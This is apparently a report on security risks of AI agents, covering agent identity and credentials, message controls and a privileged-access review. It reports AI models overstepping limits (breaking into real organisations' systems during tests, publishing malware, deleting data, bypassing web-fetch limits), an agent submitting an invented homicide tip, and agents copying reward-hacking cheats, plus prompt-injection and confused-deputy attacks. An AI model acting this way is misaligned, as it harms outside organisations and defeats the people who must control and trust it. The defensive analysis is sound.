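The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, treated the case as an example of specification gaming. ASD (2026) uses the term for shortcuts or loopholes that technically achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intent. According to The Next Web, the security researcher Florian Roth instead blamed the request, because the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue and anyone who asked for one was asking for a loophole. His criticism of the request is fair, but a human assistant would probably have told the user that there was no legitimate way to do it.

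### When evaluations reached real systems

AI laboratories run agents in far larger numbers, and often with fewer safeguards. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open.

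Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 test runs. The search missed some runs with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of an internet connection. Anthropic reported in September that it had found nothing else as serious. The four cases involved seven runs, so such behaviour was very rare across Anthropic's operations, but in most of those transcripts the model had no comparable opportunity.

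Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, where 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of the exercise, downloaded its user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped once it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

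In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and regretted having inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It now thought the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing a narrow task.

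The new view came partly from experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model midway through a recorded run and edited the evidence it was given. Mythos 5 kept going when the signs of a real system became clearer, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

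Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a true simulation and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they may be less likely to harm a real company than the 30% rate suggests.

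These failures differ from what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model acts against its instructions to pursue a goal of its own, such as protecting another model. In the four cases, the models pursued the assigned exercise too persistently, but the company found no goal beyond it and no attempt to hide evidence.

### Restrictions worked around on real websites

Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes milder behaviour that was closer to everyday work. In the cases it covers, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a live website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

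Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier cases. It briefed the White House, notified the agencies, and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Outsiders cannot check whether the impact was minimal, because the report omits the organisations' names and much of the detail.

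Newer models seem to respect boundaries more often. The tests Anthropic described in September included tasks a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most likely to leave the sandbox or act against outsiders, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so less often. Anthropic says uncertainty about its test set-up makes it hard to know how worrying the newer models' remaining violations are.

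### Permissions, judgement or test design

People who write about these incidents usually blame the agent's excessive access, a bad decision by the model, or a badly set up test. The table compares each explanation with the cases.

| Case | Too much access | Bad judgement by the model | Bad test design |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token for managing domains could delete production data | The agent guessed which system it was deleting | Does not apply |
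| Replit | The agent could change production during a freeze | It disregarded an instruction to change nothing | Does not apply |
| Gym booking | Any user could cancel anyone's place | The agent tried the flaw on a real customer | Does not apply |
| Anthropic's four cases | The test environment had an open internet connection | The models discounted or failed to check evidence about their targets | The instructions wrongly ruled out internet access |
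| October report | Agents could act on live websites | They worked around restrictions instead of stopping | Applies at most to the evaluations, not to internal use |

Test design is a well-supported explanation for the incidents it applies to. OpenAI had an almost identical accident with its testing partner Irregular. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI says its model exploited a real website because the site shared its name with a fictional target and the test environment was online by mistake. Two companies' models therefore made the same error under the same conditions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's own set-up contributed. Anthropic now asks testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The first remains a valid instruction even if someone has left the connection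 open.

But a bad set-up cannot be the whole explanation. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions online. The Next Web reports that the institute counted 19 such actions in 122 runs. The replication also kept the scenario the same, and the rate of harmful action fell from about 80% to about 30% with newer models, so that difference must come from the models.

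Every row involves excessive access. This is the most useful explanation for an organisation that deploys agents, because a customer cannot retrain the model but can change what the agent has access to. It may not be the deepest explanation, since broad access does not cause deletions by itself, and thousands of people presumably held equally broad Railway tokens without incident.

Under all three explanations, the harm would therefore have been limited if something other than the model had restricted the data, systems, actions and destinations available to the agent. Such a limit removes excess access and reduces the harm an agent can do when it judges badly or a tester gives it false information. At PocketOS, this would have meant keeping the token out of the agent's environment. Lemkin's agent needed a credential that could not write to production during the freeze. Bird could have given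 his agent a tool that only made bookings in his name, and a sealed network would have kept Anthropic's test runs away from other organisations. An agent researching public websites can often do its work without being able to submit forms.

Such limits can also fail. In its August post, Anthropic recalls that OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability, and admits that it had itself largely relied on one layer of defence. It is safer to assume that an agent will sometimes get past them, and to keep the means of recovery out of its reach too. PocketOS got its data back because Railway held copies that the agent's request did not destroy.

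Limiting an agent's access also works only as well as the organisation understands what its data can reveal. In Anthropic's salary example, the employer had already barred the agent from the personnel system. To protect the salaries, someone would also have had to notice the offer letters in shared storage and move them.

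## Risks of agents that send messages

PocketOS recovered its data from backups, but a backup can't undo a sent message. Once an email reaches another organisation, the recipient may read it, forward it or act on it. Some email programs can recall messages, but generally only within one organisation. A correction helps only if the recipient reads it before acting on the original.

A company may also never learn that its agent sent a false or misdirected message, because the harm occurs where the company cannot see it, to people who may not know they are dealing with an agent. By contrast, a company usually notices when an agent deletes its database, because its own software stops working. An agent's messages also carry the company's name, so recipients tend to trust them and a court may hold the company to them. *Agentic AI*, an early 2026 guide from the Australian law firm Mallesons, lists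 messages sent on a company's behalf as a separate risk, alongside data destruction and unauthorised purchases.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website where the police collect information from the public.

Anthropic was running an automated test in which a Claude model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or sending destructive input, but they did not bar it from submitting forms. When the model reached a page that described a killing and included a tip form, it filled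 in the form.

The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." It added that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description of the killer. It included a request for the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was made. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) says Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, but Anthropic's own report, published on 9 October, says it shared the finding on 8 October, the day the two sides met. The police had not noticed the tip before Anthropic called. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), they then found it in the website's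 records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) described this as criticism of the time Anthropic took to report it. A faster procedure for telling victims would have saved about a week, whereas a daily check of everything the test had submitted could have saved two months.

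Anthropic believes the model was producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible, but the police had no way of knowing it. They found no sign of a breach but objected that an AI system had presented an invented tip as coming from someone who knew about a homicide. The tip did little damage because of a spam label on the recipient's side, which Anthropic did not control. Without that label, detectives might have spent time looking for the invented tipster or suspected a real person.

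The instructions mainly covered accounts, purchases and damage, and a false tip involves none of these. A reviewer who wants to prevent false statements has to explicitly restrict sending messages.

Agents can also accuse people directly. Mallesons describes a simulation in which some of Anthropic's models occasionally tried to report wrongdoing to regulators and the media, and mentions an informal benchmark, SnitchBench, that tracks this behaviour across models. Reports made in a simulation reach nobody outside it, but in February 2026 an agent published an attack on a real person, the maintainer of an open-source software project. An agent's owner can delete such a post but not other people's copies of it, and the person attacked may not know whom to complain to.

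### Private data and hidden ways to send it

An agent can disclose private data by accident, for example by answering one customer with details from another's file. Attackers can also make it disclose data through prompt injection. Mallesons says the danger is greatest when a system combines sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, known as the "lethal trifecta". EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, depended on all three.

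Many tools can send information even though their descriptions do not mention messaging. For example, a calendar tool can send invitations, and a comment on a support ticket may notify every follower, including the customer. An agent that writes in a document shared with a supplier is sending the text to that supplier, and an agent that changes the document's sharing settings may disclose everything in it.

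Web addresses can also carry data, as the image link did in EchoLeak. Many chat and email programs automatically fetch images or link previews, so data can leave without the agent making the request itself. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Creating a short link also sends information out, because the company that runs the service receives the full address.

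A review that lists only the email tool is incomplete, because other tools can also send messages. For every tool, the reviewer should ask who can see the result of using it and which other programs react to it. The reviewer can test this by having the agent put a harmless, unusual phrase through each tool, then looking for that phrase in outside mailboxes, shared folders and the logs of a test website.

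### Promises the organisation may have to keep

Suppose the agent that pays invoices tells a supplier by email that the company accepts a disputed bill and will pay it by Friday. The supplier may be entitled to rely on that email, even though no money has moved and the agent may not have permission to pay the bill.

According to Mallesons, an organisation is generally bound by what its human agents do within their actual or apparent authority. It is generally not liable when an employee acts for their own purposes outside their job ("a frolic of their own"). An AI agent is an IT system, not an employee or a legal agent, so a company may be unable to use that argument for what its AI agent does.

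In 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had been misled by a chatbot on its website. The chatbot had told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his journey, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's misleading statements, but the tribunal rejected this argument.

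The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts elsewhere. The chatbot only answered questions, so the case did not test what happens when an agent signs up for a service or agrees a price. Mallesons knew of no Australian case about liability for AI agents when it wrote, though a Singaporean court had considered the effect of mistakes in automated transactions. Mallesons advises organisations to assume they will be liable for what their agents do. That is a sensible assumption for a company deciding what to let an agent say, because the argument that the company is not liable has already failed once.

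False statements to customers create a similar risk even when they contain no promise. As tool results accumulate in an agent's input, the agent becomes less accurate at recalling and reasoning about that input, a problem known as context rot. Mallesons warns that the resulting errors could breach Australian consumer law on misleading conduct. Tests that use only short conversations may miss the problem.

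### Unwanted messages in bulk

An employee who misunderstands an instruction might send a few wrong emails before a colleague notices. An agent that sends one every five seconds can email 5,000 customers in about seven hours. The cause can be as simple as a filter that selects every customer instead of only those with overdue accounts. The mail system may also report an error after it has already sent a message, so the agent keeps resending it.

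The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October were much smaller than this. Fortune reports that, besides the false tip, an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Each form may still take up a public employee's time, and an automated test that visits random pages can repeat the mistake on many sites.

Sending messages in volume also multiplies other harms. Mallesons gives the example of a debt-collection agent that sends threatening or inappropriate messages. One such message would lead to a complaint to resolve, but a regulator could intervene if the agent sent it to every debtor. Mail providers may also block the sender's address, which would stop the organisation's legitimate email.

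### Messages between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent's output becomes another's input. In the invoice example, one agent might summarise suppliers' emails while a second reads the summaries and makes payments. If an email falsely states that a supplier has changed banks, the summary may repeat this as fact. Because the summary comes from another agent inside the company, the paying agent has no sign that the claim came from an outsider. The organisation should treat the summary as untrusted, like the email, and record where each claim came from.

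Bad behaviour can also spread between agents without an attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments on the spread of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail, so an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

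In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled as accepted or rejected. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in the first 14 experiments. Its rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a note that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
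| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest agent in the team chat | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

A security reviewer who tested this agent on its own would have recorded a cheating rate of 7%, but the rate was 94% after the agent saw an accepted cheat. Catching the cheats did not fully solve the problem. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label acts as permission and that the teammate's code shows how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass.

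Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Without warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

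More reassuringly, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% of the time for those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%, so starting a new session may remove much of the influence of seeing an accepted cheat.

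The risk also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study became more likely to cheat. Vaid notes that in another study Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how the models rank may depend on the set-up.

All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the initial cheat in most experiments. The results do not show that agents would copy a colleague's improper payment or leak of customer data. Reviewers still have good reason to test agents together, with the shared records those agents will use. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

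### Controls on messages and their costs

Because nobody can recall a message reliably, most useful controls act before it leaves. Each has a cost, and none covers every harm.

| Control | What it limits | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only: a person sends each message | False statements, unwise promises, disclosures | Staff time and slower replies | Hidden channels, and errors that a tired approver overlooks |
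| Recipient allow-list | Messages to strangers and attackers | Upkeep, and new contacts have to wait | Wrong content sent to a permitted recipient |
| Volume limit | Bulk contact and repeated sending | Urgent mass notices need an exception | A single damaging message |
| Delayed sending | Errors that someone notices during the delay | Slower service | Errors that only the recipient would recognise |
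| Disclosure that an agent wrote the message | Recipients mistaking the agent for a person | Some recipients may ignore the message | The false statement itself, and probably liability for it |
| Named owner for replies and complaints | Harm that continues because nobody answers | Part of someone's working day | Harm that no recipient reports |

An allow-list that excluded public forms would have stopped the Philadelphia tip, but a volume limit would have let it through. If the tip had reached the police, a disclosure would have helped them dismiss it, and a contact address would have given them someone to ask. Anthropic has since built tooling that, according to Bot Mutiny, blocked all the incidents in its October report in tests. Blocking known cases is a sensible minimum, but it gives limited assurance about new ones.

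A customer service agent cannot work from a fixed list of recipients, because it has to answer people who have never written before. The organisation can instead let it reply only to the address that sent the message and read only that customer's records. The organisation can also supply fixed wording for prices and refunds, so the agent does not make its own promises.

Requiring a person to send every message is the most cautious arrangement, but Anthropic argues that if people have to approve every action, they might as well do the task themselves. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells agents, but approving every message would take a lot of work when an agent answers thousands of routine questions. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to draft messages for a person to send when they involve new commitments, accusations, sensitive personal data or first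 contact with strangers, and to send routine replies automatically after a short delay and within an hourly limit.

The mail system or another program outside the model should enforce these limits. For example, a mail server can refuse the 51st message in an hour whatever the model outputs. It can also keep a copy of everything sent, so the named owner can check it daily without waiting for a complaint.

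## Identity, credentials and delegated authority

A mail server can enforce an hourly limit on an agent only if it can distinguish the agent's messages from everyone else's. If the agent sends from an employee's account, the server counts its messages as the employee's. Such limits depend on authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines what they may do.

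### Three ways to give an agent access

An organisation can let an agent use a person's credentials, give it its own service account, or issue it a delegated token, which is a temporary credential that identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. Organisations usually issue delegated tokens through OAuth 2.0, the standard used when an app asks for access to someone's calendar. If the person approves, the app receives a token instead of their password.

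| Arrangement | What the logs show | What a theft exposes | What the organisation can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed credentials | The person's name, whoever acted | Everything the person can reach | The person's password or session, which locks the person out too |
| Own service account | The agent's name, but usually not who asked | Everything the account can reach, often for many users | The account, which stops the agent for everyone |
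| Delegated token | Both the agent and the person | Whatever the token permits, until it expires | One grant, leaving the person's account and other agents alone |

Letting an agent borrow a person's login is the quickest arrangement to set up. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written in March by a group that studies threats to agent identity, describes this practice as the most pressing security threat to AI agents. Members of the group reported that private equity firms had AI assistants researching acquisitions while logged in to email and shared files as a partner, and that insurers had agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. If a customer disputes one of those decisions, the insurer cannot tell from its logs whether the adjuster or the agent made it.

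These are members' observations, with no count of how many companies do this, and some members work for security vendors. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* also describes credential sharing as common. It draws on public comments and industry conversations, so the two accounts may partly share sources.

An employee can share credentials with an agent without giving it a password. NIST points out that an agent installed on a laptop often runs under the employee's own user account, so it can impersonate the employee and use all of their access. Sharing an account also makes the employee harder to protect, because security software often looks for behaviour that is unusual for a particular person, and an agent making thousands of requests under that person's name can hide an intruder doing the same.

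A service account gives the agent an identity separate from its users. This suits an agent that does not act for a particular person, such as one that checks backups every night. It works less well for an agent that takes requests from a hundred employees, because the account needs every permission that any of them might require, and a trainee can ask the agent to open files that the trainee is not allowed to open.

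### The confused deputy

The trainee's request is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a program with more privileges to act for them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies illustrated the problem in May 2026 with a hypothetical procurement agent.

In one scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates these permissions only at first deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, which the attacker could not have done directly. The logs record normal activity by a trusted agent, which delays detection.

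The procurement agent had more access than it needed, but narrowing that access would not fully solve the problem, because the agent does need to change some contracts. The systems it used also failed to check who was behind each request. The same failure occurs in another of the agencies' scenarios, in which an agent that installs software patches can write almost anywhere on company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

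The solution is to allow an action only if the agent's rights, the requesting person's rights and the limits of the task all permit it. The system would then refuse to delete the logs, because the patching agent has that right but the employee does not. In the procurement scenario, a request that did not come from an authorised person would fail. An attacker who slipped instructions into a real buyer's task would get at most that buyer's rights, and in a company with separation of duties the buyer cannot also approve the payment.

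Some agents are meant to do things their users cannot do themselves, such as a helpdesk agent that resets passwords. The users' existing rights don't show which actions they may request from these agents, so the organisation has to record this separately. Checking an agent's actions against its user's rights also cannot detect a malicious instruction that stays within those rights. If the finance director can approve any payment, an instruction injected into the director's task can make the agent approve any payment, unless the task has narrower limits.

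### Why a check at start-up is not enough

Many systems check an agent's permissions when it starts and reuse the result. This cannot work for a shared agent, because it starts before anyone has made a request. Even an agent that serves one person can still be running after that person's permissions change. If an employee starts a long task at nine and moves to another department at noon, an agent that relies on the first check can still change her old department's records at three.

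An attacker can exploit an agent's reliance on saved authorisation decisions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a customer support agent that looks up account information and has a third-party scheduling component. The organisation grants the component broad access at start-up without reviewing it properly. After an attacker compromises the component, they can use account-management functions because the agent relies on saved decisions when it should check authorisation each time. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

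Checking permissions for every action takes time and makes the agent dependent on the authorization system. If that system goes down, the agent should stop, which some businesses will find hard to accept. A compromise is to cache the results for harmless reads for a few minutes and require a new check for every consequential action.

### Task-scoped authority, step by step

An agent can carry the limits of its task in its credentials. OpenAI describes a pattern in which the agent receives a token for the task and exchanges it for narrower credentials as it works. Suppose Maria, an accounts clerk, wants the agent to pay the supplier's $4,800 bill:

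1. Maria asks the agent to pay invoice 4417. The system confirms her identity, checks that it is dealing with an approved copy of the agent, and creates a task.
2. The authorisation server, which issues tokens, creates a task token. It binds the token to Maria and to the agent's runtime, meaning the running copy of the agent, and records what the task permits.
3. The harness exchanges the task token for a credential that can read the matching purchase order and nothing else.
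4. When the figures agree, the harness requests a second credential, for the payment. The server checks Maria's current rights and the limits of the task before issuing it.
5. The payment service checks the credential and pays the supplier.
6. The credentials expire within minutes, and the server closes the task.

If the agent then detects that the document-signing subscription from the earlier example is lapsing, it has no credential to renew it. It has to request a new grant, which gives someone the chance to refuse.

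*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how an OAuth token can carry this information. One field identifies the agent, another the person, and others define where the token is valid and what it permits. The table compares a broad token for the invoice agent with the narrow one from step 4.

| Field | Before narrowing | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|
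| Agent (client_id) | A name shared by all finance software | This invoice agent |
| Acting for (sub) | Nobody in particular | Maria |
| Valid at (aud) | The whole finance system | The payment service |
| Permits (scope) | Reading and changing all suppliers, invoices and payments | One payment of $4,800 to the supplier on invoice 4417 |
| Lifetime | Four months | Five minutes |

The four-month lifetime is realistic, because members of the OpenID Foundation's group found tokens that lasted that long in working systems. A thief who stole the broad token halfway through its life would have two months to redirect supplier payments. A thief with the narrow token would have at most five minutes, and could only pay the right supplier the right amount. The token used to delete PocketOS's database was a broad one.

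A traditional OAuth scope is a fixed label, such as "write payments", that cannot specify an amount or a payee. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program include such details in its request for permission. The finance system must also be able to process and enforce these details, and many older systems cannot.

The language model should never receive any of these credentials. Kasselman and colleagues make this an absolute requirement, because a prompt injection could otherwise cause the model to reveal them. The harness or a separate credential service can attach the credential after the model produces its tool call.

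The hardest step is deciding what the task permits. Maria asks in ordinary language, and something has to translate "pay this invoice" into a payee and an amount. The framework by Kasselman and colleagues doesn't cover this translation. If the model translates the request after reading the invoice, an instruction hidden in the invoice could lead it to request a broader token. It is safer for the organisation to define the permissions for common tasks in advance and take the amount from the approved purchase order.

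Short access token lifetimes help less if the agent holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens. The OpenID Foundation warns that an agent may still have one after its task is complete. Revocation therefore has to cover refresh tokens. Responders also have to stop the agent separately, because revoking its access does not halt work already under way.

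### The Salesloft Drift breach

The sales software firm Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chat tool for company websites. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce databases, which held sales and support records. Between about 8 and 18 August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift OAuth tokens to export data from those databases, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Google's threat intelligence team knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and the security companies Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks were among those that confirmed a breach. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

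The thieves presented valid tokens, and Salesforce treated their requests as Drift's, so they did not need to trick the chatbot. The tokens were delegated credentials, so the breach also shows that delegation does little to limit a theft if the tokens grant broad access and work for anyone who holds them.

Tokens with narrower permissions would have reduced what each customer lost. Some of the stolen secrets were in support cases, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. A chat tool that records sales enquiries may have to create contacts, but it has little need to export years of support cases.

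Shorter token lifetimes alone would have helped less than tying tokens to their rightful holder, because Drift needed continuous access and held refresh tokens. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which a program must use a private key to prove that a token is its own. A thief who copies only the token cannot use it, though one who also takes the key can. Restricting the network addresses from which a token can be used has a similar effect. The identity company Okta said that such a rule had blocked an attempt to access its Salesforce data with a stolen Drift token.

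These measures might not have reduced the number of organisations affected, because Drift held access to hundreds of companies in one place. An intruder with full control of its systems could have used even narrow tokens from there. A customer reviewing an AI integration therefore has to consider what an intruder who controlled the vendor's systems could do with the vendor's access.

### The state of standards in late 2026

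NIST has published advice on agent identity but has not yet demonstrated a complete system. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session that still described the demonstration as planned. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments, which will inform a draft project description.

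Meanwhile, NIST has issued guidance in smaller pieces. In September, it finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens (NIST, 2026). *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that these cover how federal agencies and cloud providers issue, verify and revoke tokens. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series that began with the August post.

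The most detailed technical proposal is by Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta. They wrote the draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft combines existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol. Each agent gets one unique identifier and credentials that expire, and logs must record at least the agent, the person, the resource, the action and the decision. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys, which are fixed passwords for software, an "antipattern" for agent identity.

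By September, an IETF working group had adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a draft of its own. This draft can still change substantially, so no vendor can yet claim to comply with a finished standard, but buyers can use it as a list of questions for vendors.

Identity providers began releasing products before the standards were ready. In 2025 Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own entries in a company's directory, and Okta introduced Cross App Access, which lets a company control which applications an agent can connect to. Suppliers outside the identity business have followed. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform from the chipmaker that combines limits on running agents with optional hardware monitoring.

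Buying such a product doesn't narrow anyone's permissions. NIST warns that companies often carry broad roles over into modern systems, and the services an agent uses also have to accept the new credentials. In March, the OpenID Foundation noted that most direct access to AI models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required static API keys. In August, OpenAI advised companies in its guide to avoid giving agents long-lived keys. The foundation's members said that companies give their identity teams days, not months, to connect an agent, so the teams reuse existing keys.

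### What remains unsolved

Existing standards are designed for one person delegating to one program. An agent in a workplace chat channel may serve twelve people with different permissions. If it can use only the permissions that all twelve share, a trainee with little access limits what it can do for everyone. If it can use any permission that one of them has, the trainee can read the manager's files through it. The OpenID Foundation says current frameworks have no way to express either rule. Using only the permissions of whoever made the latest request is simpler, but the other eleven can still see the agent's answer, including any information they lack permission to read.

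It is also unclear when an agent should count as a different agent. Two agents that run the same model with different instructions can behave very differently, but a credential that identifies only the software does not distinguish between them. No standard settles whether an agent should keep its identity and permissions after an update.

Companies have even less control over agents that belong to their customers. If a customer gives an agent their password, the company sees an ordinary login. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Better Identity Coalition wants a way to link an agent verifiably to the person who authorised it, without exposing that person's main credentials. Existing bot detection is mostly designed to block automation and cannot recognise an agent that has permission. NIST says work on credentials for such agents is still at an early stage.

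The most serious gap arises when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose Maria asks her AI assistant to pay the week's bills. The assistant hands the job to the invoice agent, which asks a delivery company's agent whether the goods arrived. The delivery company may see only that an invoice agent is asking, with no evidence that Maria or anyone else authorised the question.

Both easy solutions are unsafe. If each agent passes on the token it received, the least secure agent in the chain holds all of Maria's delegated access. If each agent uses its own account, the logs no longer identify Maria, and every agent becomes a possible confused deputy. Ideally, each agent would exchange its token for one that still identifies Maria but permits less, so that permissions could only shrink along the chain.

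Transaction tokens, a specification still in development, do part of this. A service exchanges the token it receives for one that is valid for a single transaction, and nobody can reuse it with, say, a larger amount. Kasselman and colleagues describe them mainly for calls between the components of one service. When work crosses into another company, the other company must also decide whose tokens to trust. Existing standards address this only partly. In March, the OpenID Foundation said that transaction tokens were not yet widely implemented.

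Tokens also cannot show whether one agent's request to another makes sense. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates confused deputy attacks in which a message from one agent leads another to use its greater privileges. The paper's defence, SEAgent, labels agents and tools, tracks how information moves between them, and applies fixed rules outside the model. It stopped every attack in the paper's benchmarks, and agents using it completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent.

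This is good evidence that rules outside the model can contain attacks that spread between agents. However, the benchmarks used known attacks, and the researchers assumed trustworthy tools and agents that overstep only when an attacker prompts them. SEAgent also must observe the whole chain, which is possible inside one company but rarely across several. Within its own systems, a company can have the invoice agent obtain a new token in Maria's name for each job it receives. The assistant's message then counts only as a request, and the authorisation server decides whether Maria may make it.

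## A privileged-access review of an agent, step by step

An authorisation server enforces only the limits people choose, and the purpose of the security review is to choose them. The example in this section is an online retailer that wants a helpdesk agent to read customers' tickets, edit their records, issue refunds and send emails. The retailer and all its figures are invented.

No standard prescribes a sequence for such a review, but the guides from OpenAI and from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners together recommend nearly everything in this table.

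| Step | The reviewer receives | The reviewer asks | The reviewer produces | The step fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Owner and purpose | The team's access request | Who answers for this agent, and what must it never do? | A named owner and a purpose with exclusions | The owner is a shared mailbox, or the purpose would cover anything |
| 2. Inventory | Tool definitions, credential permissions, network settings | What can it read, change and send, and to whom? | A list of data, tools, credentials and destinations | The list repeats tool names and nobody checks what the credentials allow |
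| 3. Paths | The inventory and a diagram of data flows | How could an outsider's text, or a mistake, lead to a consequential action? | Each path, with the control that would stop it | The only control on a path is the model's good behaviour |
| 4. Effects | Spending limits, rate limits, detection times | What is the worst result before someone has to decide again? | A figure or description for each kind of harm | The figures depend on somebody noticing quickly |
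| 5. Conditions | The effects that are still too large | Which limit would contain this, and which system enforces it? | Conditions, each with an owner and a test | A condition exists only in the agent's instructions |
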